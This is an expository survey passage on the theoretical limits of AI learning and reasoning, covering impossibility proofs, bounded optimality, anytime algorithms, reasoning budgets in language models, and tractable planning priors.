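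Textbooks, proofs, recipes and computer code contain many intermediate steps, but writers leave out the ones they expect readers to fill in. Reinforcement learning can sometimes find these missing steps. The model writes many chains of thought, and training makes the ones that end in a correct answer more likely. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero this way, without worked examples, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%.

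R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, which probably matters a lot. If one chain in a thousand reaches the right answer for a good reason, a few thousand attempts give the training something to reinforce. On a random parity, however, a chain whose selection is wrong in a single bit gives the correct answer exactly half the time, no more often than a chain that chooses bits at random. The reward doesn't increase as the selection gets closer to the right one, so reinforcement learning from final answers runs into the same lack of signal as before. It works for tasks where partial progress makes a correct answer more likely or where the starting model can already do most of the steps.

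As with depth, engineers were using intermediate steps before the theorems appeared. Scratchpads came a year before the proof by Wies and colleagues, and others had already used intermediate labels for years. The theory explains why the gain can be so large, and why no amount of extra training on answers alone is guaranteed to replace it.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some researchers have also used the hardness of learning to argue against trying to build human-like machines at all. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known objections to language models and finds that many are claims about learning, even when they seem to be about what a model could represent or compute. The most formal of these is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024).

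Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method can solve a problem they call AI-by-Learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a suitable human behaviour slightly more often than chance. Her chance of finding one only has to be non-negligible.

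Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would yield fast solutions to every problem in NP. The argument then runs as follows:

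1. Suppose that some efficient method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This procedure would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most complexity theorists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so the result is conditional.

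Because of the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues expect any system built within the next few decades to be a "decoy" that makes errors in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also don't think engineers could build the capacities of the mind one at a time. If building the pieces and assembling them were both tractable, building the whole would be tractable too, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

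*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the proof's second step. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to samples from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on those samples, so the proof shows only that no efficient learner succeeds on every such source. Theorists have essentially known this since Valiant.

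Guerzhoy observes that the mathematics of the proof would stay the same if one replaced human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to distinguish bright images from dark ones. Human behaviour is highly structured (people who play chess mostly follow the rules), and the proof does not use that structure.

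Van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar, which causes further trouble for their conclusion. They chose it to make the theorem stronger, since failing at an easier task is worse. But a program that always answers "e" comfortably beats chance at predicting the next letter someone types in English. If such a crude program already meets the standard, this real human behaviour cannot be one of the theorem's hard distributions.

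A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. One might try to show this using the fact that people can follow algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would usually need pen and paper to do so. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Without those notes, the problem may be unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret pad that the learner never sees. As in Malach's theorem, learnability depends on whether the learner sees the steps.

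In his later survey, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with language, so anyone who believes that no physical process can do this efficiently must accept either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. This does little to refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from recorded human behaviour, and it had a whole planet and billions of years.

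### Hard problems and good enough answers

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes a broader form of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, had argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Progress would then gradually stop.

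Branwen replies that hardness theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that real tasks rarely demand either. For example, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet people have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the best possible. An engineer can also exploit special features of the data, accept a small chance of error, or change the task, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

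Branwen also quotes Aaronson's remark that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to brains as well as computers. To surpass people, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave them, not a way to solve every problem in NP.

This argument is a convincing reply to anyone who infers a limit on AI directly from a worst-case theorem, but it does not show that any particular task has a way around that limit. A route 0.05% longer than the shortest is nearly as good, whereas a number that is nearly a factor of a cipher's public key is worthless. The case for optimism depends on most useful tasks tolerating approximate answers, as route planning does, which seems likely but is an empirical claim rather than a theorem.

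The language models of 2026 solve problems in mathematics and programming that those of 2024 could not, although van Rooij and colleagues had written that performance could not scale up. This progress does not contradict their theorem, which covers all distributions and situations of unlimited size. They could also fairly answer that a machine may be very good at mathematics without resembling a human mind, but they would then be giving up their claim about human-level ability and keeping only the one about human likeness. Much of the progress has come in subjects where a computer can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning has the best chance of finding steps that nobody wrote down.

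## Agents that decide how long to think

A model that solves problems by writing out intermediate steps has to decide when to stop. More steps take time and may not improve the answer. In the 1980s and 1990s, several AI researchers turned the decision of when to stop thinking into a mathematical problem, treating thinking as an action whose benefit has to be weighed against the time it takes.

### The best program for a given machine

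Classical decision theory holds that a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. To write this down, let f be a function that assigns an action to everything the agent has perceived so far, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility of acting on f in a class of environments E. The perfectly rational agent follows

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E),

which means the f that makes V as large as possible. Many of these functions give answers that no machine could calculate in time, such as the perfect move in every chess position.

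Russell and Subramanian replace the function with a program l and fix the machine M. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = argmax over all l in L_M of V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run. V now measures what happens when M actually runs the program, including any delay. This standard is always achievable, because L_M is finite and some program in it must be the best. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits to fill, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them plays tournament chess as well as that computer can, although nobody knows which.

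Judging programs is different from judging actions. The best game-playing program may make a poor move in some rare position, because a rule that prevents the mistake would slow the program down in every other position.

The designer has to find the best program, not the agent. AIXItl runs all short programs before every action, whereas the computation needed to find l_opt does not count against the agent. This makes the agent fast, but the search is still enormous. Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal but points out that designing a boundedly optimal agent is typically intractable. He adds that it is not obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and the answer can change which program is best.

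### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simple case, in which a machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, it must use the output of the most accurate network that has finished.

If the machine knows how much time it has, the best program runs a single network, the most accurate one that will finish. A single network is also best if there is no deadline and every second costs the same. The interesting case is an unpredictable deadline. Suppose that there are three networks, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time, and that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The value of a program is the chance that the letter ends up in the right bin:

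| Program | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 2-second network | 0.16 |
| 5-second network | 0.25 |
| 7-second network | 0.21 |
| 2-second network, then 5-second | 0.25 |
| 2-second network, then 7-second | 0.21 |

Running the fast network first gives an early answer but delays the better one, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. If the fast network were right 30% of the time, running it and then the 5-second network would be worth 0.30, more than running any single network.

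In a more realistic test, Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, assuming that accuracy rises from 59% after one second to 99% after five. A standard optimisation method finds the best sequence of networks in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. Here that is about 1.3 million steps. At the best operating speed, six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived more irregularly.

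They concluded that an agent with limited time should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. This design feature follows from a resource bound, without relying on an unproven conjecture. But it depends on the deadline being uncertain as well as short, and on the networks being unable to use each other's work.

### Making a program interruptible

An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs. Some, called contract algorithms, must be given the deadline in advance and may produce nothing before it. Others, called interruptible algorithms, can give their best answer so far at any moment. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) observe in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that interruptible algorithms are more convenient to use, but contract algorithms are often easier to design.

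In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The computer runs the contract algorithm with a deadline of 1 step, then restarts it with deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and so on. When someone interrupts, the computer returns the result of the longest run it has finished.

The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends. The runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps are finished by step 15, and the run of 16 would end at step 31. If the interruption comes just before step 31, the best result available is from the 8-step run, although a program given the deadline in advance could have used nearly all 31 steps. The loss is a factor of 31/8, or 3.875. Just before step 63 the factor is 63/16, about 3.94, and it always stays below 4.

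Doubling is the best choice among schedules that multiply the length by a constant a each time. After a run of length a^k, the next run ends at about step a^(k+2)/(a − 1), so the worst loss approaches

a²/(a − 1).

This is 4 when a = 2, and 4.5 when a is either 1.5 or 3. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, that no schedule has a worst loss below a factor of 4 on a single processor. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the smallest possible factor with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

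*Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* emphasises that an engineer can therefore design for a known deadline first and make the program interruptible afterwards. The proofs cover every contract algorithm whose results do not get worse with more time, but they assume that each run starts from scratch, and many real programs save partial results for the next run. Chess programs had already used the method since the 1970s, searching one move deep, then two, then three. Theorists later worked out how much extra time it needs and showed that no other schedule has a better guarantee.

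### When the machine changes

A weakness of bounded optimality is that the best program depends on the machine. A program that is optimal on one computer may be mediocre on another with more memory and may not run at all on one with a different instruction set. If every machine has its own best program, there may be few general theorems to prove. By contrast, what a Turing machine can compute is the same whether it has one tape or five.

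Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every n above n₀. Here kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times as much memory). In other words, a faster machine would be enough to make l as good as any rival in the worst case. When the only goal is to solve a problem correctly and quickly, this is the usual notion of an optimal algorithm in complexity theory.

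The weaker standard produces a general result. Russell and Subramanian used the doubling schedule to build a single program that, given a suitable rule for when to stop, is asymptotically optimal for known deadlines, unpredictable deadlines and a constant cost of time. In the example with three networks, the schedule starts with a deadline of 1 second, which no network can meet. The program then runs the best network for deadlines of 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best sequence for the original machine, whenever the next letter arrives.

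This answers the objection for small differences between machines. If a program meets the standard on one machine, it also meets it on a machine a tenth as fast, with a k ten times as large, provided that extra speed never makes a program worse. The definition does not guarantee that the program will still meet the standard on a faster machine, and hardware tends to get faster. Russell and Subramanian only speculate that good designs will stay good over a wide range of speeds.

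Constant factors also don't account for differences in kind between processors. Transformers owe much of their success to chips that perform thousands of operations at once, and another architecture might well be better on a single slow processor. Nobody has used asymptotic bounded optimality to compare the two architectures.

A useful theory also needs a way to find the quantities its definitions leave unspecified, such as the accuracy of each of the mail sorter's networks. Russell and Subramanian showed that the machine can learn these accuracies. If each learned network is within ε of the best network of the same speed, and each accuracy estimate is within δ of the true value, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the best program. Finally, the theory must suit modern training, which makes small adjustments in whatever direction improves the result. Choosing from a list of programs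 provides no such direction, but training a neural network to balance accuracy against running time comes closer to providing one.

### The value of another calculation

Russell and Eric Wefald asked the question from the agent's side: is the next calculation worth doing? De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give their answer as a formula. The value of computation (VOC) for a calculation c is

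VOC(c) = E[max U(a | after c) − max U(a | now)] − cost(c),

where U(a | …) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent believes at that point, and E averages over the possible results of the calculation. The agent should do the calculation with the highest value and stop thinking when none is above zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which always takes 40 minutes, or a side road, which takes 30 or 60 minutes with equal probability. Without further calculation it takes the main road, because the side road averages 45 minutes. A one-minute calculation would predict the traffic on the side road. Half the time the robot would then switch to the side road and save 10 minutes, so the average saving is 5 minutes, and the value of the calculation is 4 minutes after subtracting the minute it takes. If the side road took 45 or 55 minutes instead, the calculation would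 be just as informative, but its value would be minus one minute because the robot would take the main road whatever the result.

An agent that judges each calculation separately can stop thinking too soon. If predicting the traffic takes two one-minute calculations, and neither reveals anything without the other, each has a negative value on its own. The robot would leave at once, although the two together are worth three minutes. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a fuller version of the theory, in which the value of a calculation includes the value of later calculations it makes possible.

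The fuller version is much harder to apply. To know the value of a calculation, the agent has to predict its possible results, which also takes time. Deciding whether that prediction is worth making raises the same problem again, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best calculations is often harder than solving the original problem.

Bounded optimality stops the regress by leaving the choice to the designer. If a program that spends 2% of its time planning its thinking does better than one that spends none or 10%, it is the better program, and it doesn't have to work out whether 2% is the right amount. This is a good answer in principle, but someone still has to find the program, so in practice researchers use approximations. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, part of Eric Horvitz's early work on the subject, used incomplete knowledge of how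 well a reasoning method performs to control how long a medical program thought before acting. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) has the agent learn the value of a calculation from experience, using the fact that this value lies between the value of the information from one more step and the value of knowing everything.

### Reasoning budgets in language models

Language models made the question expensive. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about an easy question, and each token costs money.

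De Sabbata and colleagues took their training method directly from Russell and Wefald. For a question x with correct answer y, they give a chain of thought z the reward

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, l(z) is the length of the chain in tokens and γ sets the price of length. Take γ = 0.1 and a chain of 100 tokens, which then costs 0.46. If the chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, it gains 1.39 and is well worth its cost. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, it gains only 0.05.

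In each round of training, the model wrote four reasoning chains per question and learned from the one with the highest reward. De Sabbata and colleagues compared this with STaR, a similar method that selects chains only by whether the answer is correct. Mistral 7B, one of three models they tested, wrote 114 tokens per question, compared with 157 under STaR, and was about as accurate (60.5% against 60.1%). Most of the saving came from questions that another small model could answer without reasoning, where the average chain fell from 98 tokens to 32. On the other questions, it fell from 149 to 125.

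The reward differs from the theory in two ways. VOC is predicted before the calculation, whereas the reward is calculated after the chain is complete, using the known correct answer. The reward's logarithm also penalizes going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 the same as going from 100 to 200, although the first increase adds ten times as many tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the logarithm because it made training more stable.

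Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a second, smaller one to supervise it. At breaks between paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions: let it continue, ask for brevity, tell it to skip to the essential steps, or tell it to finish. In training, every wrong answer gets the same penalty, and correct answers earn more if they are shorter than other correct answers to the same question. Wen and colleagues report results on four mathematics and science tests for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

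| Method | Accuracy | Change in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal reasoning | 53.3% | – |
| No reasoning | 47.2% | −65.3% |
| TokenSkip | 46.8% | −34.6% |
| TH2T | 54.5% | −32.6% |
| MetaCtrl | 59.0% | −47.3% |

Across seven tests, including programming, the controller cut the length by 53.3% and raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also worked on models it had not trained with, though the results were weaker on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the length fell by 45.6% and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The rival methods TokenSkip and TH2T retrain the reasoning model itself.

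The old regress remains, however, because deciding how long to think also takes computation. The controller has 4 billion parameters and has to process the reasoning of a model less than twice its size, yet its reward counts only the tokens that the reasoning model writes. Training therefore ignores the controller's own computation, which still adds to the total when the system is used.

Other savings may also be smaller than they look. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) finds that a model forced to stop reasoning too early compensates by writing a longer answer. It also criticises existing methods for greedily looking for the first point where the model can answer correctly, without analysing where the best stopping point is. By contrast, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already know when to stop, but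 that the usual way of generating text hides this.

Even if a model knows when it has finished one question, it may be bad at dividing its time between several. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order. A sensible candidate would start with the questions that earn the most points for the least work.

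The models mostly worked through the exams from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's position and when a model worked on it was 0.68, while the correlation between its points and the number of tokens spent on it was between 0 and 0.11. In exams with 20 questions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not favour questions worth more points. The strongest commercial models were not tested and might do better. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to reason well without learning to judge how valuable its reasoning is.

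An agent that makes better decisions about how long to think won't necessarily think less. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests an agent that explicitly decides which piece of work to do next. The agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, on four benchmarks with three frontier models, partly because it used more of its budget. A long attempt that fails isn't necessarily wasteful, since the agent has to judge its chances before it knows the result. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring the value of further reasoning directly, by assigning budgets at random and seeing how accuracy changes.

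The theory has influenced this work unevenly. De Sabbata and colleagues built their reward from it. Wen and colleagues describe overthinking as a failure to weigh benefits against costs, an idea that reached them partly through cognitive science, but their controller never estimates the value of a calculation. Deciding to reward short correct answers doesn't require knowledge of Russell and Wefald's work. More recently, *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Hammar and colleagues, 2026) made closer use of mathematics. It treats a model's revision of its own answer as a stopping problem and derives a threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

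Training of this kind is a rough search for a bounded-optimal program. The network's weights are the program, and training adjusts them to get more correct answers with less computation. As in Russell and Subramanian's definition, the designer does the search once, before the agent has to act.

### Designs that start from scarcity

Other researchers have tried to derive the structure of a whole mind from limited resources. Abel (2019), in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, argues that any rational agent with limited time and memory must form good concepts. Someone who planned the journey to work as 1,000 muscle movements, with ten options for each, would have 10^1000 plans to consider. If they planned it as six stages, with five options for each, such as walking or taking a bus, they would have only 15,625. The example is persuasive, but the general claim is close to true by definition, because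 Abel calls a concept good precisely when it helps an agent make better decisions with the same resources. It is harder to say which concepts are good. Abel offers only a first theory, in which good concepts balance simplicity against the quality of the resulting decisions.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes working with insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition of intelligence. An intelligent system's hardware is finite, new tasks can arrive at any time with their own deadlines, and new information may contradict the system's existing beliefs. Wang complains that most AI systems have limited resources but attempt only tasks for which those resources are enough. If an algorithm takes three seconds, a user who can wait only two gets nothing, and a user who can wait seven gets no better result for the extra time.

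Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of definition. They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources work in fundamentally different ways, and that giving a limited system more resources need not make it resemble an unlimited one. He accepts the consequence that solving a problem no longer requires intelligence once a computer has a reliable algorithm for it and enough time to run it. That consequence seems hard to accept for the sake of a definition, but his point about design doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

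Wang's system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is his attempt to meet these requirements. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. If nine of the ten swans it knows about are white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. With 90 out of 100, the frequency is the same but the confidence rises to 0.99. NARS repeatedly picks a concept, performs one small inference and moves on without waiting to finish a task, so it can report its best answer so far at any moment. It is more likely to pick concepts with higher priority. Priorities fade with time, and when memory is full, the system deletes the items with the lowest priority.

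All of these features make sense for a system short of time and memory, but Wang chose them from many possibilities. For instance, a system whose memory is full must discard something, but the limit doesn't determine what. Wang combined the features in one design because he thinks forgetting, handling contradictions and meeting deadlines are aspects of a single problem. Unlike the doubling schedule, his formula for confidence and his rule for forgetting have no theorem showing that alternatives would do worse.

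The Conscious Turing Machine, by the complexity theorists Lenore and Manuel Blum, has a more mathematical design, but its purpose is to model consciousness. It is based on Bernard Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre in which many unconscious processes form the audience and the stage holds very little. In the Blums' version, a huge number of processors work in parallel, and each keeps submitting a piece of information with a number for its importance. A knockout tournament selects one piece at a time, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors. With ten million processors, the tournament has 24 rounds.

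In each match, a piece's chance of winning is proportional to its importance, and the winner carries the combined importance of both into the next round. Suppose four pieces have importance 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last two meet in the first round. The fourth piece wins that match with probability 4/7. It then enters the final with importance 7 against an opponent with 3 and wins with probability 7/10, so its overall chance is 4/10, which is its share of the total importance. A piece's chance equals its share wherever it starts in the tournament, so no processor gains from its position.

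This theorem assumes the small stage and the tournament. The Blums took the stage from Baars's theory of the mind and did not prove that a machine with limited time or memory needs one. A stage with room for five pieces, or processors that mostly exchange messages directly, might use the same hardware better.

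## Planning in worlds with too many states

The value of one more calculation is easiest to work out for a single decision, such as which road to take. Most agents face a series of decisions, and each action changes the situation they face next. Planning means finding the best actions in such a series, and the time and memory it takes depend on how many situations the agent has to consider.

### Markov decision processes

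The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and the probability of each possible next state. The reward and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can forget how it got there. A policy assigns an action to each state and amount of time left, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

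Suppose a good machine earns 10 dollars a day and has an even chance of wearing out overnight. A worn machine earns 3 dollars a day and stays worn, unless the owner stops it for a day and pays 5 dollars for a repair. We can find the best policy by starting from the last day and working backwards:

| Days left | Good machine | Worn machine, keep running | Worn machine, repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
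| 1 | 10 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 21.25 | 9 | 11.5 |

With three days left, repairing earns 11.5 because it costs 5 and leaves a good machine for two days, which is worth 16.5. With two days left, repairing isn't worth the money.

Each row uses only the row above it, so with S states and A actions a row takes at most about S²A steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and at least as hard as any other problem in P. Highly parallel algorithms therefore probably cannot solve it very fast, but they can when each action has only one possible outcome.

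Now suppose the owner can't see the machine's condition, only whether each day's product passed inspection. This is a partially observable Markov decision process. The best action can depend on the whole record of inspections, and after 30 days there are about a billion possible records. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is then PSPACE-complete. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* explains that such a problem is apparently intractable, but that nobody can be certain without a proof that P differs from PSPACE. Some versions are undecidable, so no program can solve them however long it runs.

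Limiting the agent's memory can make planning somewhat easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. There is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

### Ten objects, ten billion states

A planning algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is only useful when there are few states. Ten objects that can each be in ten conditions have 10^10 joint states. Twenty such objects have 10^20, and a computer that processes a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years to process each one once.

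A world with many states can have a short description, since the description lists only the conditions each object can be in and the rules for changing them. But a short description does not make planning easy. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, any position can be described in 20 entries, but the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

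The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that planning from compact descriptions is PSPACE-complete even without randomness. It is still NP-complete if each action depends on only one feature of the world and changes only one. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) shows, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy for some very compact descriptions.

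In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) concludes that any realistic learning agent has to exploit some structure in its environment. For instance, parts of the world may hardly affect each other or change at very different speeds. She wants a language that can describe environments with this kind of structure but not environments where planning is intractable.

### A world that is simple but hard to learn

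An agent usually also has to learn how its world works. Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the world from the start. One might hope that simple worlds are cheap to learn, with regret of at most about

K^α × τ^β × T^δ.

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the world, τ is roughly the time needed to get from any state to any other, and T is the number of steps. The exponents are constants, and δ is less than 1, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

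Kosoy shows that no such bound can hold. In her example, the agent types bits into a terminal. If it types the right password, it earns a reward of 1 per step while it stays logged in. If it makes any mistake, it has to start again. With a random 40-bit password, describing the world takes about 40 bits plus a constant. An agent that knows the password can log in within about 40 steps, but one that doesn't needs about 550 billion attempts on average.

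If α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, for example, the hoped-for regret after 10^12 steps is at most about 1.6 billion. By then the agent has made 25 billion attempts and has only about a 2% chance of having found the password, so its regret is close to 10^12. With larger exponents, the same problem would arise for longer passwords.

The scarce resource here is experience, and more computing power would not help, because each failed attempt rules out only one password. An attempt with 39 of the 40 bits right looks like any other failure, just as a nearly correct selection of bits gets no credit in a parity problem.

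Kosoy proposes to fix this by separating a world's structure from its random details. The rule "type the password to get the reward" is structure, and the 40 bits of the password are random. She hopes for a bound in which regret grows polynomially with the amount of structure and exponentially only with the number of random bits. She has stated what such a bound might look like but has not proved one.

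### What a frugal prior would have to do

For some priors, an agent can learn and plan almost optimally in polynomial time. The simplest covers decision processes with few states, and others cover processes in which a few known features determine what happens. Kosoy finds these priors inadequate because they are too limited to describe the real world and usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

They also assume that the agent can undo whatever it does. Suppose one of two buttons leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't learn this by trial and error, because its first press settles the outcome. If such traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard. This holds even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and none involves chance.

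AIXI's prior has the opposite fault, since it includes every program. Adding a time limit, as the speed prior does, makes the predictions computable but still intractable. Kosoy suspects that such limits fail because they have nothing to do with how programs are built from parts. A frugal prior, as she defines it, would meet four requirements:

1. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
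3. For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis and of the agent's history.
4. If there are no traps, an agent can learn which hypothesis is true in polynomial time and with low regret.

The second requirement conflicts with the two that follow it. Compositional sparsity, for instance, easily satisfies the second but is too broad to make learning feasible.

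### Independent parts and separate time scales

Kosoy's most concrete candidate is compositional polytope-MDPs (MDP is short for Markov decision process), a language that combines small decision processes in two ways.

One operation combines two processes that run side by side. For example, someone can plan next month's exercise and next month's research more or less separately. The total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards from the two processes, so the planner can solve each one separately. Ten objects with ten conditions each become ten problems with ten states each, instead of one problem with ten billion states.

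The other operation puts a fast process inside a slow one. Planning a trip to Paris involves booking a hotel, navigating a website and moving a finger to the right key, but the traveller can choose a hotel without thinking about finger movements. In the formal version, the slow process stays in one state while the fast one runs for a long time. The slow process then changes state according to how often the agent took each action in each state of the fast one.

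For example, a bakery's reputation might change every few months. Each hour, the baker either bakes, which earns 20 dollars, or trains the staff, which earns nothing but improves the chance of a good reputation later. The long-term plan only has to specify the fraction p of hours to spend on training, at a cost of 20p dollars an hour. A separate short-term plan fits those hours into the day. Training is a goal in the short-term plan even though it earns nothing, and Kosoy sees this as a way to formalise instrumental goals.

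The frequencies that the agent can achieve in the fast process form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a cube. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the best point in such a shape. Kosoy concludes that planning takes time polynomial in the length of the description, even though the number of states may be exponential in that length.

This is an advance on plain decision processes, but it requires that the small processes contain no traps. The most that the agent can earn in the fast process must also be a linear function of what the slow process requires of it, as it is in the bakery. Kosoy presented the idea in a short forum post, without a full proof, and left open how much experience an agent would need to learn which of these environments it is in.

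So the language seems to meet the third requirement, but as of 2023 nobody had shown that it meets the fourth. It also seems too limited to meet the second. Most objects in a kitchen affect each other on the same time scale (a knife cuts bread, a hot pan burns butter), and neither of the language's operations allows for this. Kosoy lists adding more operations as further work.

She mentions two other candidates, string machines and infra-Bayesian logic. String machines build automata from diagrams of connected parts. They can be made as powerful as Turing machines, so the task is to restrict them enough to keep planning tractable. Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with a form of probability, but technical difficulties have so far prevented a complete definition of what its sentences mean.

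### Deep learning as a possible answer

Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers and other deep networks already learn with something like a frugal prior, which would explain why they succeed on real data despite the theorems about worst cases. But nobody has defined such a prior, and the success of neural networks is only indirect evidence for the conjecture. In her interview with Petillo, she says that theorists understand only very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. She hopes to add a theory of deep learning to her own theory once one exists.

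She gives the study of deep networks lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe. If she is right about transformers, engineers found the frugal prior by trial and error, and the theory would explain an existing design.

### Progress and criticism

Some progress since 2023 has come from outside Kosoy's programme. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2025) uses category theory, the branch of mathematics behind string machines, to study when one can safely assemble a task from smaller decision processes. Other computer scientists have built planners that work on diagrams of connected decision processes and reuse the results for each component. Neither approach provides a prior that an agent could learn with.

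Kosoy also discovered that a model she had proposed, in which the agent must work out the states for itself, already existed under the name "regular decision processes". The password problem arises there too. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo had avoided it by assuming that random behaviour has a good chance of reaching every state. That assumption excludes passwords, along with any goal that takes a long series of correct actions, such as building a clock.

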